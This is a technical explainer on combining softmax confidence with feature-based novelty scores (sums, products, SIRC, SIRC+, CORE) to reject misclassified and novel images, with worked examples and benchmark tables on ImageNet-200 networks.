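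A sum, S_1 + cS_2, tilts this line so that it falls from upper left to lower right, and the classifier accepts the points above it. The tilted line rejects more of the novel inputs at the bottom, but it also accepts misclassified inputs at the upper left and rejects correct predictions at the lower right. Wherever a point lies, a drop of 1 in the secondary score requires a rise of c in the primary score to offset it. The same rate applies to two ordinary cat photographs whose feature norms happen to differ and to an image whose norm is far below any in the training set.

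A simple model illustrates the size of the trade-off. Suppose that among correctly classified, misclassified and novel inputs alike, the two scores are uncorrelated and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Misclassified inputs average 2 lower than correctly classified ones on the primary score but have the same average on the secondary score. Novel inputs average 2 lower than correctly classified ones on both scores.

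| Weight c of the secondary score | AUROC, misclassified | AUROC, novel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 89.7% | 97.1% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 97.7% |

The secondary score adds the same random spread to correct and misclassified inputs, so the two groups overlap more even though the average gap between them doesn't shrink. A smaller weight limits the added overlap, and in this model it keeps most of the gain on novel inputs. But any weight above zero adds some overlap, and the best weight depends on novel inputs that the operator hasn't seen.

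*ViM*'s scaling does not solve this problem. It matches the average residual to the average largest logit, so the two terms have similar average sizes, but the ranking depends on how much each term varies from image to image. The scale also does not depend on whether the residual is informative, so a misleading residual is still added at full weight.

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, still use a sum, adding the energy score to a measure of direction. To measure direction, they take the part of the feature vector orthogonal to the predicted class's weights and compare its direction with the average for that class. They rescale each score by its mean and standard deviation on training data, which matches the two scores better than ViM's rescaling does because it equalises their spreads. Over five combinations of network and training data, the sum's average novelty AUROC was 84.9%, compared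 with 80.6% for energy alone.

When the two signals are added, high confidence can offset a clear sign of novelty, and a very typical direction can offset doubt about the class. The sum therefore doesn't quite act as the logical "or" that Yang and colleagues describe, in which either low confidence or an unusual direction is enough to flag an image. For example, an image two standard deviations above average in confidence and two below average in direction scores zero, the same as an average image.

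### Why a product depends on its zero point

The boundary of a product, S_1 × S_2 = t, is a curve, so the trade-off between the two scores varies along it. Offsetting a 20% drop in the secondary score always takes a 25% rise in the primary score, which is 0.05 at an MSP of 0.2 and 0.2 at an MSP of 0.8. At 0.9 this is impossible, because MSP cannot exceed 1. The secondary score therefore has the most influence among confident predictions, where, as Xia and Bouganis point out, a product loses its ability to separate correct from misclassified inputs.

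Adding a constant to the secondary score can also change how a product ranks images. Suppose image A has a primary score of 0.9 and a secondary score of 2, and image B has 0.6 and 4. Their products are 1.8 and 2.4, so B ranks higher. Adding 10 to both secondary scores makes the products 10.8 and 8.4, so A now ranks higher, even though the constant adds no information about either image. With a very large constant, the secondary scores become almost equal in relative terms, so the product ranks images almost entirely by the primary score.

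A product's ranking depends on where the secondary score has its zero, and many secondary scores have no natural zero. A residual or distance becomes negative when its sign is reversed, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the MSP ranking. With a secondary score of −2, for example, an MSP of 0.9 gives −1.8 and an MSP of 0.6 gives −1.2, so the less confident prediction ranks higher. Such a score has to be shifted or transformed before it can be used in a product, and the choice of how to do so affects every ranking. Adding a constant to the secondary score doesn't affect a sum's ranking, but changing the score's units does, whereas a product's ranking is unaffected by a change of units.

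### Results on ImageNet-200

Xia and Bouganis measured AUROC on their three ImageNet-200 networks. The first number in each cell is for separating correctly classified inputs from misclassified ones, and the second is the average for separating correctly classified inputs from novel ones.

| Score | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 / 91.5 | 89.6 / 91.9 | 90.3 / 91.9 |
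| Energy | 82.1 / 92.7 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 82.1 / 91.5 |
| ViM | 80.6 / 92.9 | 80.2 / 89.8 | 76.6 / 91.1 |
| GradNorm | 60.2 / 86.2 | 65.3 / 88.1 | 50.2 / 76.8 |

On ResNet-50, energy and ViM score a little more than one point higher than MSP at detecting novel inputs, but eight to ten points lower at detecting misclassified ones. ViM is worse than MSP at both tasks on the other two networks, and GradNorm is worse at both on all three. At a threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions, MSP accepts about 990 of ResNet-50's 1,900 errors, while energy accepts 1,330, ViM 1,490 and GradNorm 1,670.

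Most of ViM's loss on ResNet-50 comes from its energy term, which alone is 8.4 points behind MSP on misclassified inputs. Subtracting the residual lowers performance by another 1.4 points on ResNet-50 and by 5.5 on DenseNet-121. GradNorm's results fit its formula, since one factor barely changes when the classifier confuses two classes and the other, the norm, performs close to chance on ResNet-50. On DenseNet-121, misclassified inputs tend to have larger norms than correctly classified ones, and GradNorm is no better than chance at finding errors.

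Softmax entropy provides much of energy's benefit without this drawback. On ResNet-50, it reaches 92.3% on novel inputs and 90.1% on misclassified ones. It uses all the class probabilities but ignores the absolute level of the logits.

The averages also hide large differences between novel datasets. The table below shows the share of novel images each score accepts with ResNet-50 (FPR@95).

| Novel dataset | MSP | Energy | ViM |
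|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 56.8% | 29.1% | 0.3% |
| Textures | 36.6% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 59.7% | 68.7% | 80.3% |
| iNaturalist | 33.2% | 31.7% | 57.0% |
| Colonoscopy | 26.5% | 14.2% | 44.6% |

ViM is excellent on Noise and Textures, where the residual is informative. On iNaturalist and Colonoscopy, the residual alone does worse than guessing, and subtracting it from energy raises the acceptance rate for these images by 25 and 30 percentage points, respectively. Because the weight on the residual is fixed, the sum cannot limit the effect of a bad secondary score. On photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals, an operator who chose ViM for its results on textures could do much worse than with plain MSP.

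### The case for these methods

These scores were designed to detect novel inputs, so a weaker ranking of errors did not count against them. By this standard, MSP is the flawed score because it does not separate misclassified inputs from novel ones. For example, someone searching a photo archive for species missing from the classifier's training data has good reason to prefer a score that does not flag difficult pictures of known species.

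The usual threshold for novelty detection reflects this aim by accepting 95% of in-distribution images and rejecting only 5%. The ResNet-50 that Park and colleagues used misclassifies 21.3% of its test images. Even if every rejected image were an error, any score would still accept more than three quarters of the misclassified images at this threshold. A low false positive rate on such a benchmark is therefore almost no evidence of how well a score finds errors.

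The scores are still standard tools for novelty detection. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit on in-distribution data before computing the energy, so that classes with usually large logits don't make an image look more familiar. It then combines the result with other signals. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses energy, ViM and GradNorm as baselines for detecting shifted data in models that predict from tables.

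The defence fails when someone uses a novelty benchmark's ranking to choose a rejection score. Zhu and colleagues note that most inputs to a deployed system come from known classes and that errors among them are common. For such a system, a one-point gain in detecting novel inputs does not make up for a loss of eight or more points in detecting misclassified ones.

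## How does softmax-information-retaining combination (SIRC) work?

A plain sum of the two scores gives the secondary score the same weight everywhere, which damages the ranking of ordinary inputs. In 2022, Xia and Bouganis proposed softmax-information-retaining combination (SIRC) to avoid this. When an input's features look ordinary, SIRC ranks it almost entirely by the primary score, usually MSP or negative entropy. The secondary score has a large effect only when it falls far below its usual range.

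### Four assumptions about the two scores

The rule rests on four assumptions:

1. The primary score S_1 is higher for correct predictions than for misclassified or novel inputs.
2. S_1 has a maximum value, S_1max. For MSP this is 1, and for negative entropy it is 0.
3. The secondary score S_2 does not separate correct from misclassified inputs well, but it is lower for novel inputs than for in-distribution ones.
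4. S_2 helps to detect novel inputs even when S_1 is already known.

An operator can test some of this before deployment by using labelled in-distribution images to measure how S_2 relates to errors. On the ImageNet-200 ResNet-50, the norm and the residual fit the assumption well, since both detect errors about as well as guessing. The KNN distance fits it less well, but this is harmless because misclassified inputs tend to look more novel than correct ones. On DenseNet-121, the norm violates the assumption in a harmful way, because misclassified inputs tend to look more familiar than correct ones.

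The assumptions about novel inputs are harder to test because they concern images the operator has not seen. They also fail in some of the experiments. On MobileNetV2, for example, the residual is usually smaller for novel images than for correctly classified ones. The formula's design limits the harm when an assumption fails.

### The formula and its settings

SIRC computes

C = −(S_1max − S_1) × (1 + exp(−b(S_2 − a))).

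With MSP as the primary score, the first factor is 1 − MSP, the total probability that the softmax gives to the other classes. The second factor is always greater than 1 and grows as S_2 falls. The minus sign turns the product into a confidence score, which is at most zero. SIRC therefore takes the softmax's estimate of the chance of error and scales it up more when the features look unfamiliar.

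The settings a and b adapt the multiplier to the secondary score. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of S_2 on in-distribution images. Xia and Bouganis set a = μ − 3σ and b = 1/σ, and estimated μ and σ on the full ImageNet-200 training set. Choosing a and b this way requires no novel images and no retraining. If S_2 lies k standard deviations above the mean, S_2 − a = (k + 3)σ and the multiplier becomes 1 + exp(−(k + 3)). The table shows the multiplier's values and the lowest MSP that the classifier accepts when the rejection cut-off is −0.2.

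| Secondary score | Multiplier on 1 − MSP | Lowest accepted MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 1.01 | 0.801 |
| at the mean | 1.05 | 0.809 |
| 2 below | 1.37 | 0.854 |
| 3 below | 2.00 | 0.900 |
| 5 below | 8.39 | 0.976 |
| 8 below | 149 | 0.999 |

Suppose one input has an MSP of 0.95 but a secondary score five standard deviations below the mean. Its SIRC score is −0.05 × 8.39 = −0.42. Another input has an MSP of 0.70 and a secondary score equal to the mean, so its SIRC score is −0.30 × 1.05 = −0.31. The first input has the higher MSP but the lower SIRC score, so with a cut-off of −0.35, the classifier would abstain on it and accept its prediction for the second.

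Ordinary variation in the secondary score has little effect on the combined score. If two cat photographs both have an MSP of 0.95 and their secondary scores are one standard deviation above and below the mean, their combined scores are −0.051 and −0.057, respectively. For an input with an average secondary score, a difference of about half a percentage point in MSP would have the same effect.

If the secondary score is roughly normally distributed, only about one in-distribution input in 740 falls below a, where the multiplier reaches 2. If the score is skewed, many more inputs can fall below a, so it makes sense to check the distribution on held-out images before relying on the default.

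Xia and Bouganis found that the default works well, but operators can choose other values using in-distribution data alone or with synthetic novel images. They also plot a stricter version with a lower a and a higher b, which stays closer to the primary score but benefits less from the secondary one. For example, with a = μ − 4σ and b = 2/σ, the multiplier is 1.14 instead of 2 when the secondary score is three standard deviations below its mean. At five below, both settings give 8.39, and beyond that the stricter version's multiplier grows faster.

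### The shape of the boundary

For a given cut-off t, the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs consists of the points where C = t. Solving for the primary score gives

S_1 = S_1max + t / (1 + exp(−b(S_2 − a))).

The fraction 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Since t is negative, the primary score needed for acceptance is close to S_1max + t when S_2 is high and approaches S_1max as S_2 falls. It is halfway between the two at S_2 = a. With MSP and t = −0.2, the required score rises from 0.8 to 1 as S_2 falls, passing 0.9 at three standard deviations below the mean, as in the table.

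In the previous section's plot, which has the primary score on the horizontal axis and the secondary score on the vertical axis, the upper part of this boundary is almost vertical. Most correctly classified and misclassified inputs lie at that height, so the classifier separates them much as it would with MSP alone. Further down, the boundary bends to the right and excludes novel inputs with a fairly high MSP.

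Taking logarithms gives an equivalent score with the same ranking:

C_log = −log(S_1max − S_1) − log(1 + exp(−b(S_2 − a))).

Xia and Bouganis use this form in their code because it is more numerically stable. It also shows that SIRC is a sum of transformed scores. The part that depends on S_2 is nearly flat above a and nearly a straight line below it. With the default settings, this part is −0.05 at the mean of S_2, −0.69 at three standard deviations below the mean, −2.13 at five and −5.01 at eight. Far below a, each additional standard deviation lowers the combined score by about 1.

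The rise in MSP needed to offset a drop in the secondary score therefore depends on the input's scores. Suppose an input has an MSP of 0.80 and an average secondary score. If the secondary score drops by one standard deviation, the MSP must rise to about 0.815 to keep the combined score unchanged. If the secondary score starts five standard deviations below the mean, the same drop requires the MSP to rise from 0.80 to 0.92. ViM uses a weighted difference of energy and residual, so a given change in one is always offset by the same change in the other.

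Unlike a product of two confidence scores, SIRC also doesn't depend on where the secondary score's zero lies. Adding a constant to every secondary score shifts μ and a by the same amount, so S_2 − a stays the same. Changing the units changes σ in proportion, and b offsets this. Negative secondary scores, such as a negated residual, need no further adjustment.

### Very confident predictions

Because the multiplier acts on 1 − MSP, an extremely confident prediction is hard to reject. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average MSP of 0.91 on random noise. At a cut-off of −0.2, an input with that MSP is rejected if its secondary score is at least 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. At an MSP of 0.99, the secondary score has to be 5.9 standard deviations below the mean. If 1 − MSP is 0.000001, the multiplier has to reach 200,000, which requires a secondary score about 15 standard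 deviations below the mean. With each further tenfold reduction in 1 − MSP, the secondary score has to be about 2.3 standard deviations lower.

Rounding can make the MSP exactly 1, which gives a SIRC score of zero, the highest possible value, however unusual the features are. Summing the probabilities of the other classes, instead of subtracting the MSP from 1, avoids this rounding error, but for any given features the score still approaches zero as the MSP approaches 1.

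Li and colleagues use two scores with separate thresholds, one for novelty and one for confidence, and accept an input only if it passes both, so a low enough novelty score leads to rejection at any level of confidence. They argue that a single number cannot easily separate correct predictions from both errors and novel inputs. However, the operator must set a second threshold, usually without knowing what the novel inputs will look like.

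### Results with one secondary score

Xia and Bouganis first tested SIRC on the ImageNet-200 networks with the norm and the residual, then added the KNN distance in the 2024 paper. The table shows the ResNet-50 results in percent, with results for novel inputs averaged over the ten datasets.

| Primary score | Secondary score | AUROC, misclassified | AUROC, novel | FPR@95, misclassified | FPR@95, novel |
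|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | none | 90.41 | 91.50 | 52.1 | 41.3 |
| MSP | feature norm | 90.34 | 92.00 | 52.7 | 38.4 |
| MSP | residual | 90.43 | 92.94 | 52.1 | 33.6 |
| MSP | KNN distance | 90.39 | 93.03 | 52.3 | 32.6 |
| Entropy | none | 90.07 | 92.33 | 54.1 | 36.1 |
| Entropy | feature norm | 90.00 | 92.74 | 54.3 | 33.7 |
| Entropy | residual | 90.13 | 93.76 | 54.0 | 28.4 |
| Entropy | KNN distance | 90.03 | 93.74 | 54.2 | 28.3 |

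Adding a secondary score to MSP changes the AUROC for misclassified inputs by less than a tenth of a percentage point. At a threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions, the classifier accepts 990 to 1,000 of its 1,900 errors, about as many as with MSP alone, but the share of novel images it accepts falls by 3 to 9 percentage points. SIRC also does somewhat better than MSP on the ordinary novelty detection task, where misclassified inputs count as acceptable.

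The residual's average gain depends heavily on a few datasets. The share of Noise images accepted falls from 56.8% to 11.0%, and the share of Textures images from 36.6% to 19.8%. Noise alone accounts for 4.6 points of the 7.7-point average improvement across the ten datasets. Without it, the average improvement is 3.5 points. The KNN distance's gains are more even across datasets. It lowers the acceptance rate on all ten, and its average improvement without Noise is still 6.2 points.

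The three SIRC variants hardly help on Near-ImageNet-200. MSP accepts 59.7% of these images, and the variants accept between 59.4% and 60.0%. The images belong to slightly different classes from the training data, but they have no broader difference in style or subject that a class-independent score could detect. Xia and Bouganis conclude that softmax-based scores are best suited to such cases. Li and colleagues, who used separate thresholds, likewise found that novelty scores added a lot to MSP on far novel inputs but little on near ones.

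The best choice of secondary score also varies with the network:

| Network | MSP alone | With feature norm | With residual | With KNN distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.3% | 38.4% | 33.6% | 32.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 38.6% | 33.8% | 37.5% | 32.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 38.8% | 37.2% | 31.4% | 32.2% |

*Average share of novel images accepted (FPR@95).*

These differences follow how well each secondary score works on its own. The residual detects novel images much better on DenseNet-121 than on MobileNetV2, and it also adds more there. The norm shows the opposite pattern. On all three networks, SIRC's AUROC for misclassified inputs stays within 0.2 points of its primary score's.

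### How much of the gain comes from entropy?

The strongest ResNet-50 results use entropy as the primary score, so comparing them with plain MSP overstates SIRC's contribution. The share of accepted novel images falls by 12.9 points, from 41.3% with MSP to 28.4% with SIRC using entropy and the residual. Replacing MSP with entropy alone lowers the share to 36.1%, which accounts for 5.2 points, or about two fifths of the improvement. Adding the residual through SIRC contributes the remaining 7.6 points. The two gains are nearly independent, since adding the residual to MSP lowers the share by a similar 7.7 points.

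Almost all of the increase in accepted misclassifications comes from using entropy. Switching from MSP to entropy raises the share of accepted misclassifications from 52.1% to 54.1%, and adding the residual changes it only slightly, to 54.0%. In the formula, entropy replaces 1 − MSP because the maximum of −H is zero. The cat photograph with an entropy of 0.52 would score −0.55 with an average secondary score and −4.36 with one five standard deviations below the mean.

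Entropy is a worse choice on BiT ResNetV2-101, the pre-trained network with 1,000 classes, where it lowers the AUROC for misclassified inputs from 86.4% to 83.5% and reduces the share of accepted novel images by only half a percentage point. When SIRC adds the residual, the classifier accepts 22.8% of novel images with MSP and 23.0% with entropy, so MSP is better on both kinds of input. An operator can use labelled in-distribution images to measure the loss on misclassified inputs in advance, but can't measure the gain on novel inputs this way.

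The DOCTOR score, which is equivalent to the Euclidean length of the class-probability vector, is a compromise between MSP and entropy. Like MSP, it reaches its maximum of 1 when a single class has all the probability, but it also depends on how probability is spread over the other classes. On ResNet-50, SIRC with DOCTOR and the residual accepts 30.3% of novel images and 51.8% of misclassified ones. This keeps more than half of entropy's advantage over MSP without accepting more errors. On BiT, DOCTOR alone is 0.7 points below MSP in AUROC for misclassified inputs, a much smaller loss than entropy's.

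### When the secondary score fails

The residual is a misleading secondary score for the iNaturalist photographs because it usually makes them look more familiar than correctly classified images. Both ViM and SIRC can use the residual. The table compares each method with its own starting score to isolate the effect of adding the residual.

| Novel dataset and network | Energy | ViM (energy and residual) | Entropy | SIRC (entropy and residual) |
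|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist, ResNet-50 | 31.7% | 57.0% | 28.0% | 28.5% |
| iNaturalist, MobileNetV2 | 44.3% | 81.7% | 33.9% | 35.3% |
| Colonoscopy, ResNet-50 | 14.2% | 44.6% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| Textures, ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 7.6% | 30.8% | 15.7% |

*Share of novel images accepted (FPR@95).*

On iNaturalist with ResNet-50, adding the residual worsens ViM's result by 25 percentage points and SIRC's by half a point. Two standard deviations across the five training runs are 8.5 points for ViM and 3.4 for SIRC, so ViM's change is far larger than the variation between runs, while SIRC's is far smaller. MobileNetV2 is a harder test because its residual is even more misleading. Adding it raises ViM's acceptance rate by 37 points and SIRC's by 1.5.

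SIRC loses so little because its formula, unlike ViM's, limits how much a good secondary score can help a novel input. A novel input with an unusually good secondary score has a multiplier close to 1, compared with 1.05 for an average one. At a cut-off of −0.2, this lowers the MSP it needs to be accepted from 0.809 to no less than 0.800.

Some loss remains because a few correct predictions have unusually low secondary scores. SIRC moves these down the ranking, so the operator may have to lower the threshold to keep 95% of correct predictions. With a lower threshold, the classifier accepts more novel inputs, even those whose ranking barely changed because of the secondary score.

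This protection does not necessarily reduce the residual's benefit when the residual is informative. On Textures, adding the residual lowers the acceptance rate by about 15 points in both ViM and SIRC. ViM reaches the lower rate because it starts from energy, which works better than entropy on these images.

### Why a residual can slightly help to find errors

On ResNet-50, adding the residual to MSP raises the AUROC for misclassified inputs from 90.41% to 90.43%. The gain is tiny but surprising, because the residual alone does slightly worse than guessing. To investigate, Xia and Bouganis fitted linear logistic classifiers that used MSP and the residual to predict whether an ImageNet-200 test image was correctly classified. They varied the weight given to correct and misclassified images to find the best dividing line for each weighting.

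For ResNet-50, the lines tilted slightly, so the residual carried a little information about errors among images with similar MSPs. Many correct predictions with a high MSP also had unusually large residuals. When the residual is the only score, these images rank below many errors and lower its AUROC. They do little harm when the residual is combined with MSP. A correct prediction with an MSP of 0.99 and a secondary score four standard deviations below the mean gets a combined score of −0.01 × 3.72 ≈ −0.04, still far above that of a prediction with an MSP of 0.70.

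The effect is not dependable. In the same analysis, adding the residual lowered the AUROC on DenseNet-121 from 90.31% to 90.20%. No secondary score helped consistently across the networks, and no gain exceeded two standard deviations across training runs. Xia and Bouganis therefore recommend choosing a secondary score based only on how much it helps on novel inputs.

### Stated limits and later tests

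Xia and Bouganis expect adding a secondary score to slightly worsen the primary score's ranking of errors, which SIRC is not designed to improve. When they varied the share of in-distribution inputs and the relative penalties, SIRC with entropy and the residual beat plain MSP in most settings. MSP did best only when misclassifications made up nearly all the risk, because novel inputs were rare or the penalty for accepting them was small.

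Li and colleagues object that the evaluation of SIRC still treats in-distribution and novel inputs separately. This is true of the AUROC and FPR@95 results, but the tests that vary the penalties and the share of novel inputs measure risk on mixed streams. Because those tests pool the novel datasets, they still give little information about any particular stream a deployed classifier might receive.

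An independent comparison in *SCOD* (2024) confirmed that SIRC performs very well, though the paper also derives a different combination that did better. Xia and Bouganis extended the formula to several secondary scores, with one multiplier for each. They tested only convolutional networks. Shin and Kim, who call SIRC the closest earlier design to their own, tested a ViT transformer. They found that a residual-based score that didn't depend on the predicted class could worsen MSP's ranking of errors on difficult natural images.

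## Which novelty signals complement each other, and does adding more help?

With one secondary score, SIRC can only detect novel inputs that this score or the softmax reveals. The best secondary score differs between networks and kinds of image, so an operator who can't predict which novel inputs will arrive might add several. This helps only if each score provides information that the others lack.

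### What makes two signals complementary?

A secondary score complements a primary one if it still separates novel inputs from correct predictions when the primary score is known. One test is to compare the secondary scores of novel inputs and correct predictions that have nearly the same primary score, such as a maximum softmax probability between 0.80 and 0.82. If the two groups' secondary scores have the same distribution at every value of the primary score, adding the secondary score cannot help separate them.

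Xia and Bouganis tested two secondary scores, the residual and the KNN distance, using ResNet-50 and the Openimage-O photographs. Among images with similar residuals, the novel ones had larger KNN distances, so the KNN distance added information beyond the residual. The result applies only to that dataset, because two scores can complement each other on one kind of novel image but not on another.

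A score can also be informative alone and still add little. The KNN distance is better than guessing at detecting Near-ImageNet-200 images, but these images are typically no further from the training data than ordinary errors. Adding the distance to MSP through SIRC barely reduces the share of these images that the classifier accepts. Either MSP already contains most of the information in the distance, or the distance is rarely unusual enough for SIRC to use it.

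Correlation between two scores is easier to compute, but it does not measure how well they complement each other. A random number is uncorrelated with MSP and adds nothing to it, while a strongly correlated score can be very useful. Suppose blur lowers both the network's confidence and a second score, and novel images are no blurrier than familiar ones. The second score cannot detect novel images on its own, but subtracting it from the confidence score removes the effect of blur, so the result separates novel from familiar images better than confidence alone.

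The discussion of plain sums used a model of two normally distributed scores, which also illustrates both points here. In this model, the primary score alone has an AUROC of 92.1%.

| AUROC of the secondary score alone | Correlation within each group | AUROC of the best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 92.1% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 99.1% |
| 92.1% | 0 | 97.7% |
| 92.1% | 0.8 | 93.2% |

When both scores detect novel inputs equally well, a high correlation between them reduces the gain, here from 5.6 points to 1.1. Low correlation is therefore a good sign only for scores that already detect novel inputs. The gain in the second row requires giving the secondary score a negative weight, which SIRC doesn't allow.

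The correlation also depends on which inputs are included. In the third row, the scores are uncorrelated within each group, but pooling equal numbers of correct and novel inputs raises the correlation to 0.5, because both scores are high for one group and low for the other.

### SIRC+

Xia and Bouganis extended SIRC to several secondary scores by multiplying in one factor for each. They call the result SIRC+:

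C = −(S_1max − S_1) × (1 + exp(−b_2(S_2 − a_2))) × … × (1 + exp(−b_M(S_M − a_M))).

As in SIRC, a_m and b_m are set from the mean and standard deviation of score m. With three secondary scores at their means, the combined multiplier is 1.05³, or 1.16. If one falls five standard deviations below its mean, the multiplier rises to 9.2. No factor can be smaller than 1, so a score that wrongly makes the input look familiar cannot cancel the increase from another score.

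The effects of several moderately low scores also combine. Three scores that are each three standard deviations low give a multiplier of 8, about the same as one score five standard deviations low. This makes sense if the scores provide separate evidence. But if all three are low for the same reason, the rule counts the same evidence three times and can move a correct prediction with slightly odd features far down the ranking.

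The table shows the share of inputs accepted on ResNet-50 (FPR@95), with MSP as the primary score.

| Inputs | MSP alone | With norm | With residual | With KNN distance | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 52.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% | 52.3% | 52.8% |
| Novel, average of ten datasets | 41.3% | 38.4% | 33.6% | 32.6% | 27.8% |
| Textures | 36.6% | 32.0% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 13.5% |
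| Openimage-O | 43.6% | 41.4% | 40.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Colonoscopy | 26.5% | 25.3% | 27.3% | 22.4% | 22.1% |
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 59.7% | 59.8% | 60.0% | 59.4% | 60.0% |

Combining the three scores works better than using any single score on nine of the ten novel datasets. On average, the combination is 4.8 points better than the KNN distance alone, although about half of this difference comes from the Noise images, where results vary widely between training runs. The combination is slightly worse than MSP at detecting misclassified inputs, with an AUROC of 90.32% compared with 90.41%. At the usual threshold, the classifier accepts about 13 more of its 1,900 errors with the combination than with MSP.

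On the Colonoscopy frames, a strong novelty score can make up for a weak one. The residual has an AUROC of 38.1%, which is worse than chance, and adding it to MSP slightly increases the share of frames the classifier accepts. The KNN distance has an AUROC of 94.8%. In SIRC+, the residual's factor stays close to 1 for most of these frames while the KNN factor grows, so the result is about as good as with the KNN distance alone. Weak scores can still make the result slightly worse. With entropy as the primary score, the classifier accepts 14.9% of the frames using only the KNN distance and 15.1% using all three.

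Combining the three scores doesn't help on Near-ImageNet-200, because none of them captures the small class differences involved. The same holds for the other networks, where the share accepted rises from 61.1% to 61.5% on MobileNetV2 and from 59.2% to 59.8% on DenseNet-121.

Elsewhere, three scores usually find more novel inputs than the best single one, but the price varies by network.

| Network | Novel: MSP | Novel: best single score added | Novel: all three added | Misclassified: MSP | Misclassified: best single score added | Misclassified: all three added |
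|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.3% | 32.6% | 27.8% | 52.1% | 52.3% | 52.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 38.6% | 32.4% | 29.6% | 55.1% | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 38.8% | 31.4% | 28.7% | 51.8% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| BiT ResNetV2-101 | 38.8% | 22.8% | 20.2% | 61.9% | 62.4% | 64.5% |

*Share of inputs accepted (FPR@95). "Best" means best on novel inputs: the KNN distance for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, and the residual for the other two.*

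On BiT, using all three scores instead of the residual alone reduces the share of novel images accepted by 2.6 points but increases the share of errors accepted by 2.2. With DOCTOR as the primary score, the same change reduces accepted novel images by only 2.2 points and increases accepted errors by 6.4. The residual alone would be the better choice for a stream with few novel inputs.

The feature norm may cause much of this loss. Of the three scores, it helps least on BiT when added alone to MSP, and it also hurts error detection the most. Xia and Bouganis tested the scores one at a time and all together but not in pairs, so it is unclear whether leaving out the norm would keep most of the benefit.

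### How CORE works

SIRC+ combines whatever scores are available. In *CORE*, Yang and colleagues instead tried to design two signals that would complement each other, by taking them from perpendicular parts of the feature vector. The method has four steps:

1. Split the feature vector z along the weight vector w of the predicted class. The parallel part is z_∥ = (z·w / ‖w‖²)w, and the remainder is z_⊥ = z − z_∥.
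2. Before deployment, average the remainders of each class's training images and scale the average to length one. This gives a typical direction m for each class.
3. For a new input, compute the cosine between its remainder and the typical direction of its predicted class, D = z_⊥·m / ‖z_⊥‖.
4. Standardise the energy score E and the cosine D with their training means and standard deviations, then add them.

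Unlike the residual, the cosine depends on direction instead of length, and on the predicted class.

The three-feature network from earlier, with class weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), can serve as a worked example. Suppose the typical remainder for class 1 points along the second axis, the energy score has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.4, and the cosine has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2.

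| Feature vector | MSP | Energy | Remainder | Cosine | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 0.88 | 3.13 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.3 |
| (3, 1, 8) | 0.88 | 3.13 | (0, 1, 8) | 0.12 | −3.1 |
| (2.2, 0.2, 0) | 0.88 | 2.33 | (0, 0.2, 0) | 1 | −0.7 |
| (3, 2.9, 0) | 0.52 | 3.64 | (0, 2.9, 0) | 1 | 2.6 |

The cosine flags (3, 1, 8), which energy misses because the vector has the same energy as the typical vector (3, 1, 0). Energy flags (2.2, 0.2, 0), which the cosine misses because the vector's remainder is short but points in the normal direction. MSP is the same for all three vectors, so it cannot distinguish them.

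Yang and colleagues compared CORE with 16 other scores in five settings, each with eight novel datasets. The columns for energy, cosine and CORE give the average AUROC for separating novel inputs from all in-distribution ones. The correlation is between the two signals on in-distribution inputs. The last column gives the AUROC on a particularly hard near-novel dataset, which is CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 networks and SSB-Hard for the ImageNet ones.

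| Setting | Energy | Cosine | CORE | Correlation | Hard near-novel data: energy → CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% | 0.08 | 79.2% → 77.4% |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% | 0.49 | 78.7% → 76.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% | 0.32 | 70.3% → 67.6% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% | 0.07 | 71.5% → 70.1% |
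| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% | 0.06 | 79.1% → 83.1% |
| Average | 80.6% | 81.3% | 84.9% | | |

CORE had the highest average of all methods, ahead of a normalised Mahalanobis distance at 83.6% and NNGuide at 83.0%. It beat both of its parts in every setting, which is good evidence that the two complement each other for novelty detection.

On the hard near-novel datasets, however, adding the cosine made detection worse than using energy alone in four of the five settings. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because very similar classes also have similar remainder directions. But on the NINCO photographs, which they also label as near, CORE improved on energy by 3.0 to 6.5 points across the three ImageNet networks.

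### Are CORE's signals independent?

Yang and colleagues argue that CORE is robust because its signals come from perpendicular parts of the features and therefore fail almost independently. They report correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 between the signals in two test cases, compared with 0.75 for the two parts of NNGuide, which multiplies energy by a nearest-neighbour weight.

Perpendicular parts can still vary together. For example, when a car is on a road that runs north-east, its northward position determines its eastward position, and vice versa. The correlation of 0.49 on WideResNet-40-2 shows that the geometry does not even guarantee that the correlation will be weak.

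Energy also depends on the remainder, because it includes the logits of all the classes, and the remainder can change every logit except the predicted class's. In the table of feature vectors, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 2.9, 0) have the same parallel part, but the larger remainder of (3, 2.9, 0) raises the second class's logit and therefore the energy. As a result, CORE ranks this ambiguous input, whose MSP is only 0.52, above the clear one.

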